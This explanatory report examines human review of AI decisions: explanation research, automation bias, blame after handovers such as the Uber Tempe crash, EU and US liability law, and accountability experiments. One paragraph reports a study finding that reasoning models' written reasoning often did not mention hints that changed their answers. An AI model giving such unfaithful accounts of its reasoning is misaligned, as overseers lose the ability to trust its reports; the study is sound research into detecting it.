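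Most papers on explainable AI don't support their claims with tests on people. Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory searched 18,254 papers and found only 126, or 0.7%, that did, according to Bug's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima*. The researchers had expected 30% to 40%.

Sometimes an explanation fails because it answers a question the reviewer doesn't have. In Harvard Gazette's *How to reject mediocrity* (2026), the computer scientist Krzysztof Gajos recalls building a tool to help doctors choose antidepressants for patients whose earlier drugs hadn't worked. His team spent time deciding which explanations to provide, but the tool did not make the doctors more accurate. The doctors eventually realised that it was distracting them from the patient. They could do more good by discussing the options and getting the patient invested in the treatment than by finding a slightly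 better drug.

### Fok and Weld's argument

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that its faithfulness matters much less. They think these results look confusing only because researchers have focused on the wrong property.

Their main example is a maze. The AI has to answer whether a path connects the entrance to the exit. If it answers only "yes", a person can trust it, ignore it or solve the maze herself. If it also highlights a path, she can check whether the path crosses a wall. Checking a path is much quicker than finding one, so she can accept the answers that pass and spend her time on the rest. The pair can then do better than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

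Highlighting the text behind an AI's answer can let a person verify the answer in one task but not in another. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that says so, a person can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. But suppose an AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights the opening, which praises the special effects, while the review ends by calling the film terrible. A person who reads only the highlights would accept the wrong answer. To find the mistake, she has to read the whole review, which is the work the AI was supposed to save her.

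Fok and Weld give two reasons why reviewers can seldom catch an AI's wrong answer by looking for a bad explanation, such as a lung cancer detector highlighting something outside the lung. The AI can be wrong for a reason that looks sensible, so the reviewer sees nothing suspicious. It can also reach the right answer for a bad reason, and a reviewer who rejects that answer introduces a mistake.

Even a reviewer who can always tell whether the AI is right is limited by their own ability when it is wrong. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that is right on 10% of images in a task with 1,000 possible labels. Two people can always tell when it is right, and otherwise label the image themselves. One person's accuracy rises from 80% alone to 82% with the AI, and the other's rises from 50% to 55%. A yes-or-no decision is easier, because if one answer is wrong, the other must be right.

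To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they didn't. In the remaining three, they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

The split is clean, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published. One of the five successes, an experiment with a trivia quiz, is also disputed. Bansal and colleagues had listed it among the studies where the AI would have done better alone, though they noted that the AI's exact accuracy was not reported. Fok and Weld both helped write that earlier paper.

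Better support comes from experiments that vary how hard checking is. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran maze tasks with 731 people and, according to Romeo and Conti, found that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but only under certain conditions, and that people value easy explanations more when the task is hard. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes the principle as changing the mental effort and the benefit of engaging with an explanation. If solving the maze takes a minute and checking a path takes two seconds, people have a good reason to check.

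The fact-checking experiment described earlier also fits this pattern. Showing people only the evidence helped them, and it gave them something to check without a recommendation they could defer to.

Other results suggest that verifiability isn't the only factor. In an experiment on food choices with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues made some participants answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. Romeo and Conti report that these participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who simply received an explanation or an uncertainty estimate. These versions changed how much people had to think before they got the AI's help. People liked them less because they took more mental effort, so an office that chose its software by asking caseworkers which version they preferred might well choose a worse one.

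In *The Effect of AI Explanations on Medical Experts Detecting Misdiagnosis*, Aslan reports an online experiment with 202 medical experts in which feature weights were the most effective type of explanation for detecting an AI's wrong diagnosis. This is harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's argument, since they would expect feature weights to do badly. Perhaps medical experts know enough to recognise an absurd weight, which would make the list of weights partly verifiable for them. But Aslan calls the results preliminary, and even the most effective type of explanation may still not be good enough.

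Whether an explanation can be checked depends on who is reading it. People with the least medical knowledge were the most likely to be misled when an AI with explanations was wrong, according to Roxana Daneshjou, a co-author of a study on clinical diagnosis (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*). A caseworker can check whether a doctor's note contains the words "walks unaided", but may not be able to check whether a scan rules out severe arthritis.

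Some document-review systems already try to make their outputs verifiable. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes software that has reviewers complete their own evaluation first, then compares it with the AI's and shows excerpts from the source document and links to the relevant policy clauses. It aims to let reviewers verify claims "without redoing the entire evaluation". This describes how the system should work and isn't evidence that reviewers catch more errors with it. An excerpt can also match the source exactly and still leave out a sentence that contradicts it.

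Many parts of a decision can't be verified. A page reference can't prove whether ten minutes is "a reasonable period" to stand, or that the claimant will still be ill next year. Fok and Weld think that most real tasks are like this. But a caseworker can check some parts of a benefits decision, such as whether a specialist has examined the claimant. The office could give evidence for those parts and mark the others as matters of judgement.

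### Faithful reasons

Fok and Weld's claim that faithfulness matters less is about single decisions. A faithful explanation could still help by exposing an AI that relied on the wrong things, and regulators had hoped that clinicians would catch bad advice this way. A study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, tested this. A deliberately biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations showed that the AI was relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but they did not help clinicians regain the lost accuracy.

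The explanations exposed the fault, but the clinicians didn't use that information. Jabbour, one of the researchers, said that developers need better ways to make a model's reasons clear to clinicians. That may be right, but a busy doctor looking at a highlighted area on an X-ray has to notice that the area is irrelevant, conclude that the model's answer is unreliable, and then make the diagnosis without it.

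Researchers can test whether a language model's written reasons reflect how it reached its answer by adding a hint to the question and checking whether those reasons mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied this test to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Both models are now old, so the percentages may be different for current ones. A benefits office could use the same method by changing only the postcode on a sample of claims and checking whether the result changed while the stated reasons stayed the same.

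Faithfulness matters most when a reviewer must judge whether the AI's reason is acceptable as well as whether its answer is right. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acting as lenders used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. An unfaithful explanation that mentioned only income would have given them no reason to object. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) also reports a benefit, in a parole experiment, but the researchers simulated both the AI's advice and its explanations, which they acknowledge limits how far the result applies to real systems.

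Chan also found that participants whose bonuses depended on whether borrowers repaid asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were presented as purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden, which suggests that participants were avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than the effort of reading. A caseworker with a daily target might have a similar reason not to open an explanation. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations that would have improved their accuracy by adding to what they already knew.

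### Confidence scores

Explanations are much longer than confidence scores, but in Bansal and colleagues' experiments they added little when people already had the AI's answer and its confidence score. Everyone who received the answer also saw the score, so the experiments don't show how much the score itself helped.

The scores did contain useful information. For the beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues split the 50 examples at the AI's median confidence, which was 89.2%. The AI was wrong on seven of the 25 examples below that level and only one of the 25 above it, so a person who checked only the less confident half would have looked at seven of the eight errors. However, the AI's original scores were poorly calibrated, and they had to be adjusted using separate data before they were shown. An office that displayed the raw scores might mislead its caseworkers.

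The office in the invented case already used most of this information to choose which claims to escalate, so the caseworker knows the software is unsure before she looks at the number. Among claims that all score 62%, the number doesn't help her tell wrong outputs from right ones.

Reviewers may also check less when they see a single score. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment in which 93 people selected job candidates using an AI dashboard. Those who saw one overall matching score spent less time checking than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, although their decisions were no worse. Participants who were told that the AI could make errors checked more thoroughly.

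The caseworker could still use the difference between 62% and 79% to decide which claims to spend longer on.

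## Who answers for the decision once a person has approved it?

A caseworker who approves a wrong refusal may face blame, discipline or a lawsuit, and different people decide each one. Anyone can blame her, including a newspaper with few of the facts. Her employer decides whether to warn, retrain or dismiss her. Only a court can hold her legally liable and order her to pay compensation or, in a criminal case, punish her. She could therefore get most of the blame while her employer pays all of the compensation.

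### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that operators with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. This can happen by accident or by design. The title compares these operators to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed human error. But managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that started the accident, and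 had kept the reactor running.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. News reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes. Elish thinks the rules for certifying autopilots contributed to this focus. Under those rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can be at fault. By the same logic, benefits software that escalates a claim at 62% has worked correctly, and the caseworker is responsible for any error after that.

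Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led technicians to give patients massive overdoses. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign of the malfunction, and investigators had traced the fault before the story became public. Elish expects moral crumple zones, where operators take the blame for failures they had little control over, mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

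The invented benefits case resembles the Therac-25 accidents because the error comes to light slowly and nothing on the caseworker's screen reveals it. But she could have opened the file containing the rheumatologist's letter, so the mistake still looks like hers. An office that gives reviewers access to more evidence but no time to read it may expose them to more blame without improving their decisions.

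Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents and the headlines about them. The operators made serious mistakes, and the official investigations also discussed wider causes. She accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines can't be accountable in the same way. The cases show that blame can concentrate on the operator, but not how often it does. She also examines public perception, not legal liability.

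### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if the system failed. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Vasquez looked up about one second before the impact and began steering 0.02 seconds before it.

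Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in an emergency, and relied on the driver to do so. According to Meyer (2019), Uber disabled automatic braking to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. The car therefore couldn't brake hard despite several seconds of warning, and the driver was looking down.

Police and Vasquez's lawyers disagree about what she was looking at. Police said she was streaming a television show on a phone. Her lawyers said she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports.

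The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the collision was the driver's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her personal phone. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency. The board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of decisions by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

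Uber's legal problems ended much sooner than Vasquez's. *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) reported a settlement on undisclosed terms eleven days after the crash. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (KPBS, 2019). According to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in July 2023. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

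This is only partly a moral crumple zone, because Vasquez could have watched the road and braked. The prosecutor told the judge that doing so was her only job. That could be true, and so could her lawyer's reply that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, so an accident was only a matter of time, as NHPR reports.

Uber also faced a civil claim and commercial damage. It settled with the family and stopped testing in Arizona, where the governor had banned its self-driving cars. But having a person at the wheel added a defendant, and she was the only one charged with a crime and convicted.

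### How people assign fault after a handover

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery tested how jury-eligible Americans assign fault when a machine hands over control before something goes wrong. In the first experiment, 30 people read 16 accident reports in which a car's AI had told the human driver to take over. The reports varied in how long the driver then had before the accident, how difficult the conditions were and how much recent practice the driver had. Participants rated fault from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), with 50 meaning equal fault.

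The average rating was 12.5. No report averaged as high as 28, although Avery had written many of them to suggest the AI was to blame. Other groups compared the driver with the AI's developers or with the company that created it, and their ratings averaged 12.5 and 15.4 respectively. So people weren't sparing the AI merely because blaming a machine seems silly.

Another 35 people gave similar answers whether Avery asked about fault, blame, causation or legal liability. If jurors think the same way, a driver they blame morally may also lose in court, even though the law treats these as separate questions.

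These results don't show that people blame drivers too much. In some of the reports, the driver had been in control for half an hour or more, and a driver who crashes after that long may well be at fault. Also, no version had one human hand the wheel to another.

Avery's second experiment did include a human-to-human handover, and it was much closer to a review step. The 130 participants read about a judge who set bail at $40,000 for a Black defendant, when $5,000 would arguably have been more standard. The judge had followed a recommendation from an AI in one version and from a human expert in the other. The court later dismissed the charges, and researchers who audited the case concluded that racial bias might have affected the bail decision. Participants rated who was responsible on a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely whoever made the recommendation), and the average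 was 37.6 for the AI version and 46.8 for the human version. Although the judge had the same duty to review the case in both versions, people held the judge more responsible for following the AI than for following the human expert.

Avery argues that people assign fault to those they consider capable of moral choice. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100, the human expert's at 50 and the AI's at 18, and higher ratings were correlated with more fault. This correlation fits Avery's explanation but doesn't prove it. People might also think that a judge should check a recommendation from a machine more carefully than one from an expert.

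In a follow-up with 80 people, half also read that handovers put the person who receives the decision at a disadvantage. Their average was 49.4, close to equal fault, compared with 38.3 for the others. The added text stated outright that handovers set people up for failure, so some participants may just have repeated that view. All the samples were small, and participants read a short story online, whereas jurors hear both sides and deliberate. But the result suggests that a reviewer's lawyer should tell the jury how much time and information the reviewer had, because jurors may not think of it themselves.

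### Discipline at work

An employer can discipline a reviewer without a trial, and often has most of the evidence. In the benefits office, the manager who sets the four-minute limit may also read the log, interpret the error and decide what happens to the caseworker.

Her protection depends largely on where she works. Most private employers in the US can dismiss staff for almost any reason the law doesn't specifically forbid. In Britain, an employee who has worked long enough to qualify can challenge an unfair dismissal, and a tribunal will examine whether the employer acted reasonably. A caseworker who could show that nobody can read 140 pages in four minutes would have a good argument in Britain and possibly none in the US.

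An organisation can also record an error under someone's name without punishing them. The VA's inspectors attributed one mistake to the claims processor but addressed all their recommendations to management. The reviewer's risk from a logged approval therefore depends on how the employer uses its logs.

### When a human step counts in EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions, with safeguards, for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. For contracts and consent, the safeguards include the right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

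Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person. European data protection authorities reject token approval in their guidelines on automated decisions, so the benefits office can't avoid Article 22 by having a caseworker confirm refusals she hasn't read. They expect a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The caseworker has the authority, but she can't consider all the data in four minutes.

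In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a similar problem involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. It reasoned that people would otherwise be less protected, because the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender might not know how the score was calculated.

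The ruling left national courts to decide what counts as "strongly". According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. A benefits office whose caseworkers confirm 99% of refusals might look similar. But a high confirmation rate alone doesn't prove that nobody is checking, just as it doesn't for programmers who approve a coding agent's commands.

The main duties under the GDPR fall on organisations that control how personal data is used, not normally on an employee who signs a decision as part of her job. In a case like SCHUFA's, even the company that supplied the score may remain responsible after she signs.

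### How the AI Act divides the work

The EU's AI Act regulates human review more directly. For "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and public benefits, Article 14 requires providers (the organisations that supply the systems) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires deployers (the organisations that use the systems) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

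Neither duty applies yet, because the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware" that they may rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. Automation bias is the only one it names, although reviewers can also err by rejecting good advice.

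Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticise the Act for giving this duty to the provider, while the bias appears in the deployer's workplace. They trace this to EU product safety law, which concentrates on the company that supplies a product. But they cite psychological research showing that automation bias also has individual, motivational and organisational causes, few of which a provider controls. In the benefits office, for example, the provider could put a warning about automation bias on every screen, and the office could still keep its four-minute limit.

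The duty would also be hard to enforce. To prove that bias changed a decision, somebody has to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many decisions nobody does. A regulator could more easily check whether the provider had displayed a warning, but warnings alone don't do much. Laux and Ruschemeier propose technical standards that refer to the latest research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. (Ben Green, another critic of oversight rules, doubts more generally that people can do what such rules require of them.)

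The deployer's duty may be stronger than this criticism implies. Article 26 requires deployers to give "support" to the people who oversee a system, and a regulator could reasonably take that to include enough time. If so, the office would breach its own duty by giving a caseworker four minutes to review 140 pages, regardless of any warnings the provider put on the screen.

### Suing over an approved decision

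Regulators can fine an organisation, but a fine doesn't compensate the person harmed. In US negligence law, that person has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm. Avery explains that the failure must be a factual cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. It must also be a proximate cause, which often depends on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable.

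Both a wrong output and its approval can meet this test. Suppose an AI recommends the wrong drug, a hospital doctor approves it and the patient is injured. The patient might sue the doctor, the hospital and the AI's provider. The AI's provider could argue that the doctor's approval was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between the provider's mistake and the injury.

Some jurors might accept that. When Avery asked whether the human driver's behaviour superseded any negligence on the AI's side, the average answer was 66 on a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 100 (definitely yes). But courts usually expect a superseding cause to be unforeseeable, and a provider can hardly claim that a doctor following its software was unforeseeable.

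A notice telling the reviewer to check every output may not protect the provider either. Avery cites the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, under which a product's maker should choose a safer design over a warning if the design is reasonable and the warning would leave a significant risk. A screen that lists unread pages could be such a design. However, American courts have disagreed about whether software is a "product" covered by these rules.

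The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer also can't reduce what it owes the injured person by showing that a third party contributed to the damage. If defective software and a careless doctor together injure a patient, the patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer.

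The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. So it would do little for someone whose only loss was a disability benefit.

In the US, *Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a provider can avoid a lawsuit by attributing decisions to its customers' staff. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software without success. Workday replied that employers made the hiring decisions.

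In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the work of rejecting some candidates and advancing others to it. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

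The agent theory makes Workday a possible defendant, but the employers can still be held liable. The recruiter who pressed "reject" faces less legal risk, because most federal appeals courts have held that the main federal employment discrimination laws don't make individual employees personally liable.

Since July 2026, a health insurer in Arizona can't refuse a claim on grounds of medical necessity until a medical director has reviewed it individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, which would include software. The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because somebody would have to show that a doctor who agreed with the software hadn't also formed their own opinion.

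The Arizona rule may also increase the doctor's professional risk. In 1997 an Arizona appeals court held that the state medical board had authority over an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve gallbladder surgery. A doctor who signs a careless refusal could therefore have to answer to the medical board as well as to their employer.

### Does approval release anyone?

In most legal systems, an employer has to pay for harm that its staff negligently cause in the course of their work, a rule called vicarious liability. An office that adds a caseworker is therefore liable for her mistakes as well as its own. Countries differ on whether the injured person can sue her too.

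| Reviewer | Who normally answers to the injured person | Can the cost reach the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| Private employee in the US | The employer, the employee or both | Yes, though the employer usually has more money and is the more attractive target |
| Federal employee in the US | The government, where the law allows a claim | Rarely, because the government replaces the employee as defendant in most negligence cases |
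| Public official in Germany | The state | Only if the state reclaims the money after deliberate or grossly negligent conduct |
| Employee in France | The employer | Rarely, if she stayed within her assigned task |
| Employee in Spain | The employer, the employee or both | Yes, and the employer can try to reclaim what it paid |
| Self-employed professional | The professional | Yes, unless an insurer pays |

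Approval can still shift liability from one organisation to another. Suppose a court values the injured patient's loss at $100,000, and the jury puts 80% of the fault on the doctor who approved the drug and 20% on the provider. Some states, including Arizona for most claims, make each defendant pay only its own share. The provider then pays $20,000, and if the doctor is an employee, the hospital is liable for the other $80,000. If the jury had blamed only the software, the provider would have owed the full $100,000, so the approval step has moved $80,000 of liability from the provider to the hospital.

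If jurors blame people after a handover as readily as Avery's participants did, providers have a good reason to insist that a person approve every output. They can also write this requirement into their contracts and make the deployer promise to cover any claims. A hospital that buys such a system and has a doctor sign each decision would then be protecting the provider, though it might think it is protecting itself.

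The individual reviewer bears the loss mainly when her employer can't bear it for her. Vasquez had to serve her probation herself, and a doctor who loses a medical licence can't pass that loss to the hospital. Self-employed reviewers have no employer to share the loss, and employees can lose their protection if they cause harm deliberately or act far outside their job.

None of this is likely to happen to the caseworker in the benefits office. A claimant who wins an appeal gets the benefit from the office, and negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial loss. The caseworker realistically risks blame from her manager, a bad performance record or dismissal. These could be serious and might change how she reviews later claims, but they don't reduce what the office owes the claimant.

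### A proposed test of fault

The legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta compares Spain and France and proposes four conditions for deciding when a reviewer had enough control to be at fault (*Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). The table shows how they apply to the caseworker and to Uber's safety driver.

| Condition | Caseworker | Safety driver |
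|---|---|---|
| Access to relevant information | Not in practice, because she had four minutes for 140 pages | Yes, through the windscreen |
| Functional understanding | Partly, because she knew the software was unsure but not why | Probably, because her job was to step in if the system failed |
| A real possibility of contradiction | Doubtful, because she had a "Reverse" button but no grounds for using it | Yes, she could overrule the car |
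| Effective power to intervene | Partly, because she could reverse the refusal but not request evidence | Yes, if she saw the danger in time |

The test separates the two cases sensibly. The caseworker had little control over the decision that bears her name, while the driver had considerable control and didn't use it. Silva Urdaneta treats logs and other records as evidence, not as a further condition of control. A name and a time in the database would help a court establish who pressed "Confirm", but not whether she could have known better.

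If the caseworker lacked control, a court would still have to determine who controlled the conditions that mattered before holding the office or the provider liable. In the benefits case, the office set the time limit and the provider built software that didn't report the unread page, so either or both might be at fault.

The claimant must also show that the poor review caused a loss, which is difficult when even a good reviewer might have missed the letter. Silva Urdaneta suggests that courts could sometimes use the loss-of-chance doctrine, which compensates people for losing a chance of a better result. If the benefit was worth €10,000 and a properly equipped reviewer would have caught the error 40% of the time, a court might award €4,000. The catch rate would then be evidence of how much the office owed, even if the office had measured it only to improve its software.

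The four conditions alone don't settle how to treat human limits on attention. Vasquez could look at the road at any moment, but people are bad at watching an automated system that rarely needs them. If a court considers how well an ordinary person can pay attention over a whole shift, she had less control than the table suggests, and Uber, which lacked adequate measures against complacency, was more to blame. That would not fully excuse her, because the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes and the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

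## Does being answerable make reviewers judge better?

A caseworker who expects blame for a wrong refusal has a good reason to read the file more carefully. If she does, moving the risk of blame to her also improves the decision. This is a serious objection to the claim that escalation can move blame without improving accuracy. People rely on the same incentive when they ask an engineer to sign a drawing.

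Being answerable could help even a perfectly rational reviewer. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models a person who receives AI advice and then chooses how much effort to put into checking. The advice can make her final decisions worse by leaving her confident enough to skip a check she would otherwise have made.

Suppose a caseworker would be right 50% of the time if she guessed and 95% of the time if she spent an hour on the file. She thinks the hour is worth it if it adds at least 20 percentage points. Without software it adds 45, so she reads the file. With software that is right 80% of the time, the hour would add only 15 points, so she accepts the software's answer and her accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. Suppose the office then doubles the penalty for a wrong decision, and the penalty is her only reason to avoid mistakes. A gain of 10 points is now enough to justify the hour, so she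 goes back to reading the file and her accuracy returns to 95%.

Being answerable can improve reviewers' judgement only if they are able to detect errors and act on them, and only if they are penalised for poor judgement, not merely for disagreeing with the machine. The caseworker with four minutes and two buttons can rarely detect an error, however severe the penalty for missing one.

### Students, pilots and fallible aids

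The best-known test of accountability with automation is *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. It belongs to a series of experiments with simulated flight tasks. Skitka describes an earlier one in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In that experiment, students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid told some of them when to press a button. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

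The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students who had no aid at all missed only 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the other instruments contradicted every one. (They still did better overall, because the aid helped them with the other 88 events.)

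Skitka, Mosier and Burdick then tested whether accountability would reduce these errors. Students made fewer of them when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Having to answer for something else, such as how fast they responded, did not have the same effect.

This result supports the objection, but errors in the task were unusually easy to detect and act on. A student only had to glance at a gauge that was never wrong and press a button. The kind of accountability also made a difference, and many offices use a kind that is unlikely to help. A caseworker whose manager counts decisions per hour, for example, is accountable mainly for speed.

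Imposing accountability had less effect on professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that it did not significantly change pilots' performance in simulated flights. However, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots, in which participants who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

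The link between feeling accountable and checking is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both. Imposed accountability may have had no effect because pilots already answer for their passengers' lives and their own licences, so an experimenter's instructions added little. The same could be true of doctors and experienced caseworkers. If so, making them more answerable would do little, even though answerability matters a lot to them.

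In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability with automation. One was the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. The other, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students who were not accountable made more errors with the less reliable aid, and accountability removed the difference.

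Wilkins had forty people play a resource-management game with an AI partner, and half of them expected an interview about it afterwards. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the players who expected an interview shared more resources with the AI and took more time. But Wilkins found no significant change in the pair's combined score. The experiment did not test whether people catch an AI's errors.

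Wilkins also cites a review by Lerner and Tetlock of accountability between people. They found that accountability usually helps most when people learn before deciding that they will have to answer for the decision, and when they don't know what their audience thinks. Wilkins points out that workers usually know who their audience is. A caseworker who knows that her manager dislikes reversals can protect herself by confirming the decision, which takes less thought than working out the right answer.

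### Who pays for errors, and who pays for review?

Exposure also affects the provider that writes the advice. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a provider whose algorithm gives each case a well-calibrated score. The provider can share the score or send vaguer advice to a human decision maker, who has the final say. She can act on the advice at once or pay for a review. If her decision is wrong, she and the provider share the loss.

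Starting a review takes effort, so the reviewer will start one only if the advice leaves her unsure enough. Yang shows that the provider does best by giving advice that leaves her at the point where she switches between acting at once and reviewing, even if this hides differences between scores. The provider may give the same vague advice on a case she would otherwise have refused at once and on one she would otherwise have approved at once.

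A much simpler version with invented numbers shows why a provider might do this. Suppose half of all claims each have a 10% chance of being eligible, and the other half each have a 90% chance. A wrong decision costs $100, which the benefits office and the provider split equally. A review costs the office $15 and always finds the right answer.

If the provider reports the exact scores, the office can refuse the first group, approve the second and be wrong 10% of the time. Its expected loss is $5 a claim, so it has no reason to pay $15 for a review. The provider also expects to lose $5.

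But the provider could mark every claim "uncertain". The office would then know only that about half the claimants are eligible. Guessing would cost it an expected $25 a claim, so it would pay $15 for a review instead. The provider would lose nothing, and the total cost per claim would rise from $10 to $15.

Reviewing every claim without software would have cost the office the same $15, and letting the software decide alone would have cost only $10. This is an example of Yang's main result, that a person and an algorithm together can do worse than the better of the two alone, even without automation bias. The reviews in this example remove every error, so the office wastes only money. An office with a fixed number of caseworkers would also have less time for claims that needed a review more.

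Yang finds that shifting liability towards the decision maker reduces the distortion, and a later version of *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability* states that full liability eliminates it. The invented example works the same way. If the office bears the whole $100, the provider loses nothing regardless of what it reports, so it has no reason to be vague. Given the exact scores, the office decides at once, because its expected loss from doing so is $10, which is less than the price of a review.

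The improvement in the example comes from the provider, which no longer gains by provoking unnecessary reviews. The reviewer hasn't become more careful, so the example supports the objection less than it seems to.

Yang's result also depends on a decision maker who interprets the advice correctly, can get a review whenever she thinks one is worthwhile, and bears both the burden of reviews and the consequences of errors. No single person in the benefits case fits this description. The office decides how much time to allow for review, while the caseworker gets the blame. Increasing her liability for errors wouldn't give her a fifth minute. The model is therefore a better argument for holding the office liable than for holding the caseworker liable.

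Yang also starts from an algorithm that already exists. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, by Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), adds the earlier stage, when a manufacturer decides how accurate to make the AI. They find that the user should bear all the liability if she judges the AI's accuracy correctly. A hospital that has to pay for every error will pay less for an inaccurate AI, so the manufacturer has a reason to make an accurate one.

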